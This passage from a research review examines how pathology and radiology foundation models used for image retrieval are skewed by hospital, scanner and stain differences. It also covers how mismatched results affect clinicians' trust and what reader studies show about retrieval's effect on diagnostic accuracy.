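The triplet test looks at two candidates at a time. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, look at a whole result list. For each image they take the 50 nearest neighbours, and they define the robustness index over the full dataset as

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

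If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the query's cancer type and 40 share its hospital, R is 30/40, or 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences the neighbourhood more than the hospital does. A neighbour that shares both counts in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls R towards 1 and understates how much the model favours one feature over the other.

de Jong and colleagues used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five sources. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 was at 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84, so a newer version is not always an improvement. From Phikon-v2's embeddings, a simple classifier could name the hospital with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

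When a nearest-neighbour vote gave the wrong cancer type, they also checked where the misleading neighbours came from. With five sources, about 20% should have come from the query's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

The Kömen and de Jong teams jointly published a larger benchmark, PathoROB (2025), which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index uses a different scale, on which 1 means full robustness, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ratios. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models tested on PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust.

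Studies disagree on whether more training data helps. PathoROB found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across 20 models. Zhang and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they compared only five pathology models, and Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship among 14. PathoROB's result is probably the best evidence because it covers the most models. Even so, models trained on more than a million slides are still affected by irrelevant features.

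A buyer can use published rankings as a first filter. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduced a newer measure, CRoMa, and found that 20 models ranked similarly on three benchmarks. The size of the problem varies between archives much more than the ranking does. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) ran PathoROB on Phikon-v2 and got an index of 0.768 on one of its three datasets and 0.019 on another.

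### Separating the scanner from the laboratory

Differences between hospitals have many causes. To isolate the scanner's effect, Thiringer and colleagues took 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital and digitised each on five scanners. The tissue, the cut and the dye were identical in all five copies, so any difference between the embeddings had to come from scanning.

Most of the 14 models produced embeddings that strongly reflected which scanner was used, and this changed the overall layout of the cases and their nearest neighbours. None was reliably robust to a change of scanner. Models trained on images with captions seemed more robust, but they were not among the best at predicting grade and tumour markers. Across scanners, the predicted probabilities shifted but the accuracy of the predictions, measured by AUC, stayed largely the same, so an evaluation based only on AUC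 would have missed the effect.

Filiot and colleagues automatically grouped Phikon-v2's embeddings of images from five Dutch hospitals. They then scored how well the groups matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The score was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. In a plot, the embeddings from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into one cloud, while those from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds. In this case the scanner seems to have mattered more than the laboratory.

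In the same paper, Filiot and colleagues also searched for a patch of tissue among images from other scanners, with near-identical neighbouring patches as decoys. H-optimus-0 reached a mean average precision of 0.91 on this task, although it scored only 18% on the TCGA triplets. Finding the same tissue again is a lenient test of retrieval because two scans of it share thousands of small details. Tumours from two patients share only a general pattern, which a difference in colour can more easily outweigh.

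### What stain normalisation fixes

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a common target before the network embeds it. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours. The Macenko method estimates how much of each dye is present, then adjusts the dyes separately.

Both methods remove part of the problem. Kömen and colleagues found that they made the hospital harder to identify for every model, and that the effect was larger for classifiers based on distance than for those that could weight each coordinate. This should help retrieval, because it suggests that normalisation removes some of the most dominant differences. But the classifiers that could weight each coordinate still identified the hospital with over 80% accuracy on the lung images and over 97% on the lymph node images for most models. In the experiment with swapped hospitals,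 normalisation raised accuracy, but it stayed below chance.

Recolouring cannot correct for differences in tissue thickness or scanner sharpness. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the PathoROB team combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the embeddings, and performance still dropped between hospitals. de Jong and colleagues doubt that any correction after training can cleanly remove information about the hospital from the embedding. Hospitals treat different patients, so this information probably overlaps with information about disease. Retraining the network appears to work better. Filiot and colleagues used it to raise the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports more robust models after a small update based on matched images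 of the same tissue.

### The same problem in radiology

Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared the nearest neighbours that 18 public models found for the same images. On average, two models agreed on fewer than one of the ten nearest neighbours of a chest X-ray. Their agreement depended more on the image's dataset and view (the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest) than on the medical findings. This evidence is indirect because the study examined what the models have in common, not what drives each model's own ranking.

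Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also ran a triplet test with expert judgements, which MOSAIC lacks. Two radiologists saw a reference X-ray and two candidates, and chose the clinically more similar candidate. No model matched their choices significantly more often than chance. A test of this kind could miss modest agreement, but a developer who uses one of these models as is has no good reason to assume that its distances reflect a radiologist's idea of similarity.

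The type of scan also matters. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing scanners reduced trained networks' performance in 11 of 14 settings. On average, the loss was worst for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. Those networks did not perform retrieval, but the minimal loss for CT is mildly encouraging for the commercial search products, which work on chest CT.

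### Checking a local archive

Because the effect varies so much between archives, a published score cannot replace a local test. An evaluator can run the following checks with the system's embeddings, the diagnoses and a record of each image's source. The source can be a hospital, a laboratory, a scanner or, in radiology, a view. Within a single hospital, it can be the period before or after a change of scanner or dye supplier.

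1. **Tabulate diagnosis against source.** Keep only diagnoses with a reasonable number of patients from at least two sources. If a diagnosis comes from one source only, no test can separate the two.

2. **Count where the results come from.** Run a few hundred searches, exclude other images of the query's own patient, and look at the results that share the query's diagnosis. Suppose 30% of the archive's cases with that diagnosis come from the query's laboratory. A ranking unaffected by the laboratory would draw about 30% of these results from there. If the figure is 80%, the laboratory or something that goes with it is driving the ranking. Repeat the count for results with the wrong diagnosis, as de Jong and colleagues did.

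3. **Build local triplets.** Follow the MOSAIC recipe, and make a second set in which all three images come from one source. The difference between the two scores is the cost of crossing sources. With 400 triplets the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and wider if the same few patients appear again and again.

4. **Rescan some slides.** Put the same slides through a second scanner and search with each copy in turn. Thiringer and colleagues measure how often the nearest neighbour is the same slide, and also what share of the k nearest neighbours stays the same whichever scanner is used. The second figure is more useful, since finding the same slide is easy. If only four of the ten results survive a change of scanner, then the scanner decides most of what the clinician sees.

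5. **Change one property at a time.** Recolour the query, blur it slightly or compress it, and run the search again. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate changes in the two standard tissue dyes towards measured targets, which keeps the changes realistic. If recolouring replaces most of the list, stain is a likely cause and normalisation is worth trying. If the list hardly moves but the earlier checks failed, the cause is probably something else, such as section thickness or sharpness.

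6. **Show the failures to a specialist.** Give a pathologist or radiologist a sample of the failed triplets without saying where the images came from or which answer the label favours. Where the specialist sides with the system, the label was too coarse and the failure should not count against the ranking.

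## How mismatched results distract clinicians and weaken trust

When a past case ranks high because of its stain or its scanner, the clinician still has to examine and interpret it. Cai and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this affects clinicians. They recorded and interviewed twelve pathologists as they searched for prostate cases, both with SMILY's refinement tools and with a plain ranked list. Their observations suggest that irrelevant images use up pathologists' attention, weaken their belief that the tool is competent, make its next results hard to predict, and leave them unsure whether the tool or their own reading is wrong.

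The study has measurements for two of the four effects. Activity logs provide evidence about attention, and the pathologists rated the software's capability higher with the refinement tools than without them. The evidence for the other two effects is a handful of remarks, and the paper does not report how many pathologists made each one. The experiment did not vary the number of mismatched results, so the claim that mismatches caused the doubt is an inference. It is a reasonable one because some of the pathologists gave this reason themselves.

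### What pathologists wanted from the search

The design work before this trial helps explain the reactions. Cai and colleagues met three pathologists for an hour about every other week and asked them to think aloud while looking at search results. The pathologists wanted to tell the software which feature mattered in each case. One imagined pointing to a gland and saying "that's the thing!" Other features, which the pathologists called "sheets", "rosette" or "silky", run through the whole image, so they can't be selected by drawing a box. The pathologists also wanted to choose which diagnoses to compare, and to see several variants of each so they would not miss an unusual form.

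A plain ranked list meets none of these needs. A pathologist who sees that the search has matched the wrong gland cannot correct the search and can only skip the result. Three people who helped design a prototype can offer good ideas about what to build, but they cannot show how common each need is among pathologists.

### Attention spent on irrelevant images

One pathologist in the trial called an irrelevant result "sort of a red herring" because it looked like the query but the resemblance was "not important". Such an image probably takes longer to dismiss than one that looks nothing like the query, because the pathologist first has to work out that the resemblance doesn't matter.

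This led to more searching. According to the activity logs, the pathologists went through an average of 2.6 extra pages of results with the plain ranked list, compared with 0.4 when they had refinement tools. At about 15 images a page, that is roughly 39 extra images against 6. One pathologist described "looking through possibly hundreds of images". Another doubted that going through more pages was worth the effort, because the software ranks the images on each later page as less similar.

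Viewing fewer pages does not necessarily save time, because adjusting a search takes time too. In the logs, the median round took 86 seconds when users picked good results as examples and 15 seconds when they used the sliders for named features. Part of the difference in pages viewed must also come from the interface itself, since users of the plain list can do little except turn the page.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured attention more directly, though not in image search. They asked 38 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for mannequins that stood in for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors then saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, a third of which were deliberately unsafe. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI's screen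 37% more often when its advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations against 700), but they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. Doctors probably should look harder at an odd drug dose, but an irrelevant image in a list of search results doesn't deserve the same attention.

### Doubt about the tool's competence

Another pathologist whom Cai and colleagues interviewed complained that a result "looks nothing like my grade 3", meaning the query image, and added, "That fact is making me doubt this thing." The pathologist had begun to doubt the whole tool because of one image, an example of the coarse trust that Lee and See warned about.

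Trust suffered most when the pathologists could not work out why the software had returned an image. However, one pathologist said "I don't quite trust the system yet", and the "yet" suggests that a run of good results might have changed their mind. The remark is evidence only about trust, so it doesn't show that the pathologist ignored later results. Larger studies that follow use over time are needed to find out whether clinicians give up on such a tool.

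### Guessing what the search will return

A search tool with a known weakness, such as overrating single nuclei, can still be useful because pathologists can allow for it. But these pathologists had to guess why the results didn't match. One thought that the software "must have been picking up on some of these single nuclei". Another blamed a big benign gland that took up a quarter of the image, and a third suspected that the system was trying to imitate the human brain.

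Some of these theories can be tested, and one pathologist wanted to crop out a gland and search again to see what changed. The theory about the brain does not help predict the next result. Cai and colleagues do not report whether any of the theories were right. There is reason to doubt the theories, because a pathologist looking for an explanation in the tissue may never think of the scanner or the section's thickness.

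Evidence from a different kind of tool supports this effect. In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) watched eight pathologists from one medical centre look for tumour in lymph node slides. Their software, Impetus, drew boxes around the regions to examine first. One pathologist found the boxes "a little bit random", and another said they did not match "what my brain thinks I am looking for". The researchers had explained beforehand that the boxes marked visual outliers. All eight pathologists said they understood this general explanation, but they still could not make sense of particular boxes, and one began to suspect that the software was picking out fat. The pathologists could correct the software by labelling regions, but they tended to go back to reading the slide by hand.

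### Doubt about who is wrong

SMILY kept showing one pathologist images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN), an abnormal growth of the cells lining the prostate's glands. The pathologist could not see why and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." Either the search was matching an irrelevant feature or the tissue contained PIN that the pathologist had missed, and the list of results would look the same in both cases. Some of the pathologists tried to find out which it was by removing whatever they thought was causing the unexpected results and searching again.

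The intensive-care experiment shows that this kind of doubt can lead doctors to seek a second opinion. They wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one. Festor and colleagues also found that junior doctors asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Residents may therefore be more likely than experienced pathologists to blame themselves for a strange search result, although nobody has tested this in image retrieval.

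### Why a visible mismatch may cost more trust than a wrong score

If a classifier reports a 70% probability of the wrong Gleason grade, the pathologist has nothing to check, and the error may come to light much later or never. But a retrieved image appears next to the query, so the pathologist can judge it at once, using their strongest skill.

A list of results also has many chances to include an obvious mismatch. If one result in ten is glaringly irrelevant, and the errors are independent, a page of 15 has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of containing at least one. A classifier with the same error rate would give one wrong score in every ten cases, and the pathologist might not notice it.

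*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of this idea. Twelve British radiographers, all trained to write diagnoses from X-rays, each read 18 examinations of arms, hands and shoulders. For each examination, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then its verdict of normal or abnormal, and rated their trust after each step. Agreement with the heatmap correlated more strongly with trust (0.52 or 0.58, depending on the statistic) than agreement with the verdict did (0.31 or 0.37). The radiographers rejected the heatmap's location entirely on 45.8% of abnormal examinations, even though they agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study.

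This fits the idea that people judge a tool by the part they can inspect, but it doesn't prove it. The verdict was seldom in dispute, so that measure varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The heatmap also always came first. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would show clinicians equally wrong outputs, some as images and some as scores.

Clinicians can also come to trust a tool more when its results are easy to check by eye. The pathologists who used Impetus quickly accepted its result when it reported a large tumour, which they could confirm at a glance. When it reported no tumour, they read the slide themselves anyway, because only a full search could confirm that. A visible mismatch is probably less dangerous than a wrong score, since the clinician can recognise it and move on. A retrieved case that looks right but has the wrong diagnosis, like case B in the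 two-coordinate example, is more dangerous, and it may not reduce clinicians' trust in the tool at all.

### How people react after seeing an algorithm err

The best-known experiments on this question are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which tested almost 2,400 laboratory volunteers and online workers rather than clinicians. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model or a human, usually themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their cash bonus.

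Four of the studies varied whether participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the right answers. Those who did were less likely to bet on the model, although the human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Even people who had watched the model beat the human were less likely to bet on it, though for them the effect was statistically significant in only three of the four studies. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

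Part of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest study, people who had seen neither forecaster at work expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. People who had seen the model estimated about 15, which was closer to the truth, but they were more likely than the first group to choose the worse forecaster.

Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see, and the argument for hidden scores rests on the same idea. But their participants faced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a clinician can ignore one retrieved case and use the next. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

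Other researchers have found limits to the effect. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They accept that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err, so the preference may last only until the first visible mistake. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people's aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error became smaller. Clinicians may therefore lose little trust in a search that returns slightly imperfect matches, but more if even one image looks nothing like the query.

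Studies of clinicians disagree. At a Copenhagen hospital, a local expert judged that a newly installed AI for knee osteoarthritis had misclassified its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then surveyed the radiology staff for *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023). The staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* suggests algorithm aversion as a possible reason, particularly among experienced examiners. Their greater confidence in their own judgement would explain the disregarded advice equally well, even if they were not reacting to an earlier error.

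Trust can also grow with use. *AI can help doctors work faster* (Söderlund Leifler, 2022) describes a tool that marks suspected cancer in lymph nodes. Six pathologists evaluated it. According to its developer, Martin Lindvall, most users ignored the suggestions at first but used them more over time. Users could return to reading the whole slide at any point, which may have made the tool's mistakes easier to tolerate.

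Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found reports of both over-reliance and collapsing trust. Only 57 of the studies measured trust, mostly by asking users about it, and only six checked whether it was calibrated. The reviewers write that trust sometimes collapsed after errors even when the AI was performing within expected bounds, but the two studies they cite are poor support for this. One is the intensive-care experiment, where the unsafe doses were extreme by design and the main result was how often doctors rejected them.

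The other is Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They gave 94 student and qualified radiographers an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Trust fell during the study, as it should have with an AI that was wrong so often. The evidence that clinicians overreact to an occasional error is therefore weaker than the review suggests.

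### When the unexpected result is right

A drop in trust is harmful only if the tool deserved more trust. The pathologist who questioned their own reading because of PIN may have been right to do so, and Cai and colleagues point out that a surprising result can be "fortuitous" if it makes an expert reconsider. The three pathologists in the design work had wanted to know what else the tissue could be, and a search that never surprised them would not have answered that question.

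A second look helps only if the clinician can tell a useful surprise from a useless one. The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' study were fairly good at this. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The distinction is probably harder to make in image retrieval, where a strange result can come from a missed feature in the tissue or from the dye. Cai and colleagues do not report whether the tissue that prompted the pathologist's doubt contained PIN, so that surprise could have been either a warning or a distraction.

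## Whether retrieval helps diagnosis, and when clinicians stop using it

In a reader study, researchers know the correct diagnosis for every case, so they can better judge whether a surprising search result was a warning or a distraction. They cannot determine this from interviews. In most reader studies, clinicians were more accurate with retrieval, but the largest found no benefit. Several published gains also shrink when accuracy with and without retrieval is compared on the same kinds of cases.

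### Two skin studies with opposite results

The largest study, run from Vienna, was *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and 13 co-authors. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose magnified images of pigmented skin lesions online. Each test had 28 images, four from each of seven diagnoses. Participants first named a diagnosis unaided, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again. Three came from the same neural network: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar past images. The fourth showed how often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis.

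The network's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Retrieval did not improve accuracy, and participants took an average of 16.5 seconds with the retrieved images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no support. They enlarged few of the retrieved thumbnails at the start and even fewer as they went on, which Tschandl and colleagues took as a sign that participants were ignoring the images.

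Three years later, a much smaller study found a large benefit. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested one experienced dermatologist and eight residents in Zurich. Each diagnosed 100 images unaided and, after a day's break, diagnosed the same images again, each shown with the six most similar past cases. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

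The "saliency" in the title refers to maps of the pixels that most influence a network's classification. Gassner and colleagues fed these maps back into the network as a fourth channel alongside the image's red, green and blue. In computer tests, this raised the share of correct diagnoses among the first six results from 65% to 81%, averaged over the seven diagnoses. But the participants never saw the maps, and no group searched with a version of the software that didn't use them, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed to the clinicians' improvement.

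The layout of the results is a more likely reason for the difference between the two studies. In Zurich, each of the six images had a coloured border that gave its diagnosis. Participants could see, for example, that five of the six were moles, and the most common diagnosis on the list was right 89% of the time. The Vienna software showed the four closest images from each of the seven diagnoses. Every diagnosis appeared equally often, so participants had to work out which group looked most like the query. In the 2018 dermatoscopy study, counting the diagnoses among 16 retrieved images did about as well as a classifier, but the Vienna layout made such a count uninformative. The results for the other kinds of support also fit this explanation. Accuracy improved when participants saw the earlier readers' choices, which ranked the seven diagnoses too, but not when they saw the single malignancy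 probability.

The mix of lesions also helped the Zurich group. Moles made up almost 80% of their test images, so always answering "mole" would have scored far higher than the participants did unaided. In Vienna's balanced tests, the same answer would have been right one time in seven. Many of the Zurich participants' errors were moles mistaken for melanoma, and a retrieved list full of moles corrects that error. With retrieval, they called 81 harmless or less dangerous lesions melanoma instead of 171, and they missed 14 of 64 melanomas instead of 21.

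Some of the Zurich gain may also come from diagnosing the same images a second time. The researchers rotated the images by 180 degrees to make them harder to recognise, but no comparison group diagnosed them twice without retrieval.

### Mandatory and optional searches in lung CT

Böttcher and colleagues tested the Siemens search tool on 28 chest CT scans, 24 with interstitial lung disease and four normal. They split the scans into two sets of 14. Two radiology residents read each set twice, which gave 28 readings per session. The residents could consult books and websites throughout.

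| Session | Scans | Search tool | Correct diagnoses | Searches rated relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Set 1 | Not available | 10 of 28 (35.7%) | – |
| B | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |
| C | Set 1 again | Mandatory | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |
| D | Set 2 again | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 35.7% in session A to 53.6% in session D, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). The two sessions also covered different patients, and the residents used the tool in only 15 of the 28 readings in session D. They never read session D's scans without access to the tool, so those scans may have been easier. Comparing sessions A and C is fairer because they used the same scans, six weeks apart. Correct diagnoses rose from 10 to 13, but one resident accounted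 for the whole increase, and the other got five of 14 right both times.

The claim that the tool saves time has a similar problem. On the same scans, the residents spent less time looking at the images (54 seconds instead of 104) but more time on research (81 seconds instead of 31). The total fell from 166 to 145 seconds, but the change was not significant.

The relevance ratings are more informative. The residents called a search relevant if it helped them decide or made them more confident. They rated 39.3% of searches relevant when they had to search, compared with 61.1% and 66.7% when they could choose. Choice did not necessarily improve the results, because radiologists who can choose will skip scans where a search seems pointless. These include normal scans, which the residents always recognised and for which the database has no match. If the normal scans were split evenly between the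 sets, leaving them out would raise the 39.3% to 46% at most. The rest of the difference probably comes from other scans on which the residents did not want help. Requiring a search for every case would therefore produce many searches that users consider useless.

An expert with more than ten years of experience also searched all 28 cases. In 16 of the 24 abnormal scans (66.7%), the software's first result shared a visible pattern with the region the expert had marked. This rate was lower than for either resident (about 78% and 70%). Yet the expert rated the search relevant in 27 of the 28 cases, so they must have rated it relevant in at least seven of the eight mismatches and at least three of the four normal scans.

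Böttcher and colleagues suggest that residents find retrieved cases harder to interpret. An expert may be able to use a mismatched case to rule out a disease. The software also displays typical signs, alternative diagnoses and pitfalls for each disease, and the expert may have valued that text more than the images. There was only one expert, who may also have rated generously.

The expert's lower matching rate may not mean worse searches. A result counted as a match if it shared at least one pattern with any marked region. The resident with the highest rate marked 2.3 regions per patient on average, while the expert marked one, so the resident had more chances of a match. The paper's advice to mark several regions relies on this comparison.

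### When a tool changes how often people look things up

In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2022), Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues tested a prototype of contextflow's lung search on 108 CT scans, most of them showing diffuse lung disease. Eight radiologists each read 27 scans without the tool and, about a year later, 27 different scans with it. They report that reading time fell by 31.3% with the tool and accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%. This rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

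Those accuracy figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up, which happened in 43% of readings without the tool and 72% with it. Radiologists tend to look things up when they are unsure, and a quick search tool leads them to do so for easier cases too. Including those easier cases raises the average accuracy of the looked-up readings, even if the tool doesn't change any diagnosis. Across all readings, accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it.

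The time saving is larger but also uncertain. The average over all readings fell from 279 to 222 seconds, or 20%. The 31.3% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up, but the tool itself changed how often they did. Readings also became faster when the radiologist looked nothing up and so didn't use the tool (115 seconds instead of 186). Perhaps only the easiest cases remained in that group, or the radiologists had become quicker after another year of practice. Everyone read without the tool first, so the study cannot separate these explanations. Some of the researchers worked for contextflow.

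The best-designed of the radiology studies is *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025). In it, 36 radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin diagnosed growths in and around the eye from MRI scans. These growths are rare enough that 28 of the 36 had little or no experience with them. Each radiologist read eight cases, four with the search tool and four without, and half began with the tool. Six radiologists read each of the 48 cases, three with the tool and three without. With or without the tool, they could use Google and reference sites such as Radiopaedia. A specialist who did not know which readings had used the tool then judged whether each diagnosis would have led to the right treatment.

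Accuracy was 63.2% without the tool and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049). The difference is only just significant, but the comparison is fair because it includes every reading. Average reading time barely changed, from 260 seconds without the tool to 257 with it.

Rumberger and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, based on what the radiologists used. Accuracy was 55.9% with only the usual references, 70.6% with only the search tool and 83.3% with both. But the radiologists looked nothing up in 43 readings without the tool and 11 with it. Subtracting from the published counts shows that they got 80% of those 54 readings right. Here too, having the tool probably led radiologists to look up easier cases. The same problem affects the reported 29% time saving. The increase of about ten percentage points across all readings is the better estimate of what a hospital would gain by installing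 the tool.

### A reader study in pathology

In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested PathSearch, their pathology search system, which is newer than SMILY. Four pathologists from three medical centres diagnosed 50 slides. A month later, they diagnosed the same slides in a new order, with the five most similar past slides for reference.

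Half of the slides were liver cancers that the pathologists had to sort into four grades. Average accuracy on these rose from 51% to 81%, and all four pathologists improved. The other half were lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer, and accuracy on these rose from 85% to 91%. The pathologists also agreed with each other more, and kappa for the liver grades rose from 0.20 to 0.54. Part of that increase could come from all four seeing the same reference slides, which would make their answers more similar whether or not the slides helped.

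The liver result is the most encouraging evidence for retrieval in grading, but it comes from only 25 slides, all from one hospital's collection and scanned on the same model of scanner. The paper's computer tests used each liver slide to search only the others in that collection, so differences between laboratories could not affect the ranking.

### The studies compared

Two other lung CT studies report large gains. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues had three novices and three residents read 50 scans, first unaided and two months later with retrieval. The novices' scores rose from 18% to 84%, 28% to 82%, and 44% to 90%. In *AI co-pilot* (2023), Haubold, Zeng and colleagues had five residents read 50 scans of rare lung diseases, then read them again with retrieval three months later.

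If a paper reports accuracy over all readings of comparable cases, the table gives that figure. The averages for the Pogarell study and the results for the Haubold study come from Böttcher and colleagues.

| Study | Readers and cases | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Time per case | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tschandl and colleagues, skin | 302 readers, 28 images per test | – | No improvement | 5.6 s without, 16.5 s with | Layout hid which diagnosis was most common |
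| Gassner and colleagues, skin | 9 readers, 100 images each | 62.2% | 84.9% | Not reported | Same images a day later |
| Böttcher and colleagues, lung CT | 2 residents, 14 scans | 35.7% | 46.4% | 166 s without, 145 s with | Very few readings |
| Röhrich and colleagues, lung CT | 8 radiologists, 108 scans | 44.9% | 46.7% | 279 s without, 222 s with | Phases a year apart |
| Rumberger and colleagues, orbital MRI | 36 radiologists, 48 scans | 63.2% | 73.6% | 260 s without, 257 s with | Four cases per reader with the tool |
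| Wang and colleagues, liver grading | 4 pathologists, 25 slides | 51% | 81% | Not reported | One hospital's slides |
| Wang and colleagues, lymph nodes | 4 pathologists, 25 slides | 85% | 91% | Not reported | Little room to improve |
| Pogarell and colleagues, lung CT | 3 novices, 3 residents, 50 scans | 30.0% novices, 60.7% residents | 85.3% novices, 93.3% residents | – | No references in the unaided reading |
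| Haubold and colleagues, lung CT | 5 residents, 50 scans | 18.4% | 33.6% | 34% longer at first, later 7% longer | No references in the unaided reading |

The gains vary partly because readers had different reference material available without the tool. In the Pogarell and Haubold studies, they had none in the first round. The retrieval software then gave them similar images and written information, and in the Pogarell study they could also narrow the list by clinical facts such as smoking. A good textbook would probably have provided some of the same benefit. The gains were smaller where radiologists could consult their usual references in both rounds, at about two percentage points for Röhrich, ten for Rumberger and eleven for Böttcher. Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) also allowed references and found a rise from 46.1% to 60.9%, according to Böttcher and colleagues. These figures are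 more relevant to a hospital whose radiologists already use Radiopaedia.

Most of these studies also put the unaided reading first, so readers had more practice by the time they got the tool, and in many of the studies they were looking at the same images again. Of the studies in the table, only Rumberger's had half the readers start with retrieval.

### When retrieval lowered accuracy

A retrieval tool can improve diagnostic accuracy on average and still lower it in some cases. In the orbital study, accuracy was higher with the tool in 21 cases, unchanged in 18 and lower in nine. In three of those nine cases, two of the three radiologists working without the tool made the correct diagnosis, but none of the three using it did.

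The main article doesn't establish that misleading matches caused these reversals. Rumberger and colleagues leave their discussion of the three cases to a supplement and state that they did not evaluate the effect of confusing or irrelevant results. Chance could explain some of the reversals. If the tool made no difference and every radiologist had an even chance of getting a certain case right, two of three would succeed without the tool and none of three with it about 5% of the time (0.375 × 0.125). If all 48 cases were like this, about two would show the pattern by chance. Many of the actual cases were easier, which makes the pattern less likely, so three is a little more than chance would suggest but far from proof of harm.

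They also found no clear link between how well the software retrieved each disease and how accurately the radiologists diagnosed it. With 20 diseases spread over 48 cases, the study could have detected only a strong link. Still, a buyer can't assume that a higher retrieval score will produce better diagnoses.

In the Zurich skin study, participants used retrieval to correct 224 of the 340 diagnoses they had got wrong without it, but they also changed 20 of their 560 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The new answer was the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images in 12 of those 20 cases, but not in the other eight, so the images may well have misled participants in the 12.

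The ratio of 224 to 20 is reassuring only if the search is as accurate as this one and the mix of cases is similar. Tschandl and colleagues found that readers were less accurate with deliberately wrong class probabilities than with no aid, but none of the studies here ran the same test with retrieved images.

### Do clinicians stop searching?

The evidence that use falls over time comes mainly from the Vienna study, where participants enlarged fewer and fewer thumbnails. This measure is imperfect because they could have looked at the thumbnails without enlarging them. If they did ignore the images, they were right to, because the images tripled the time per lesion and did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

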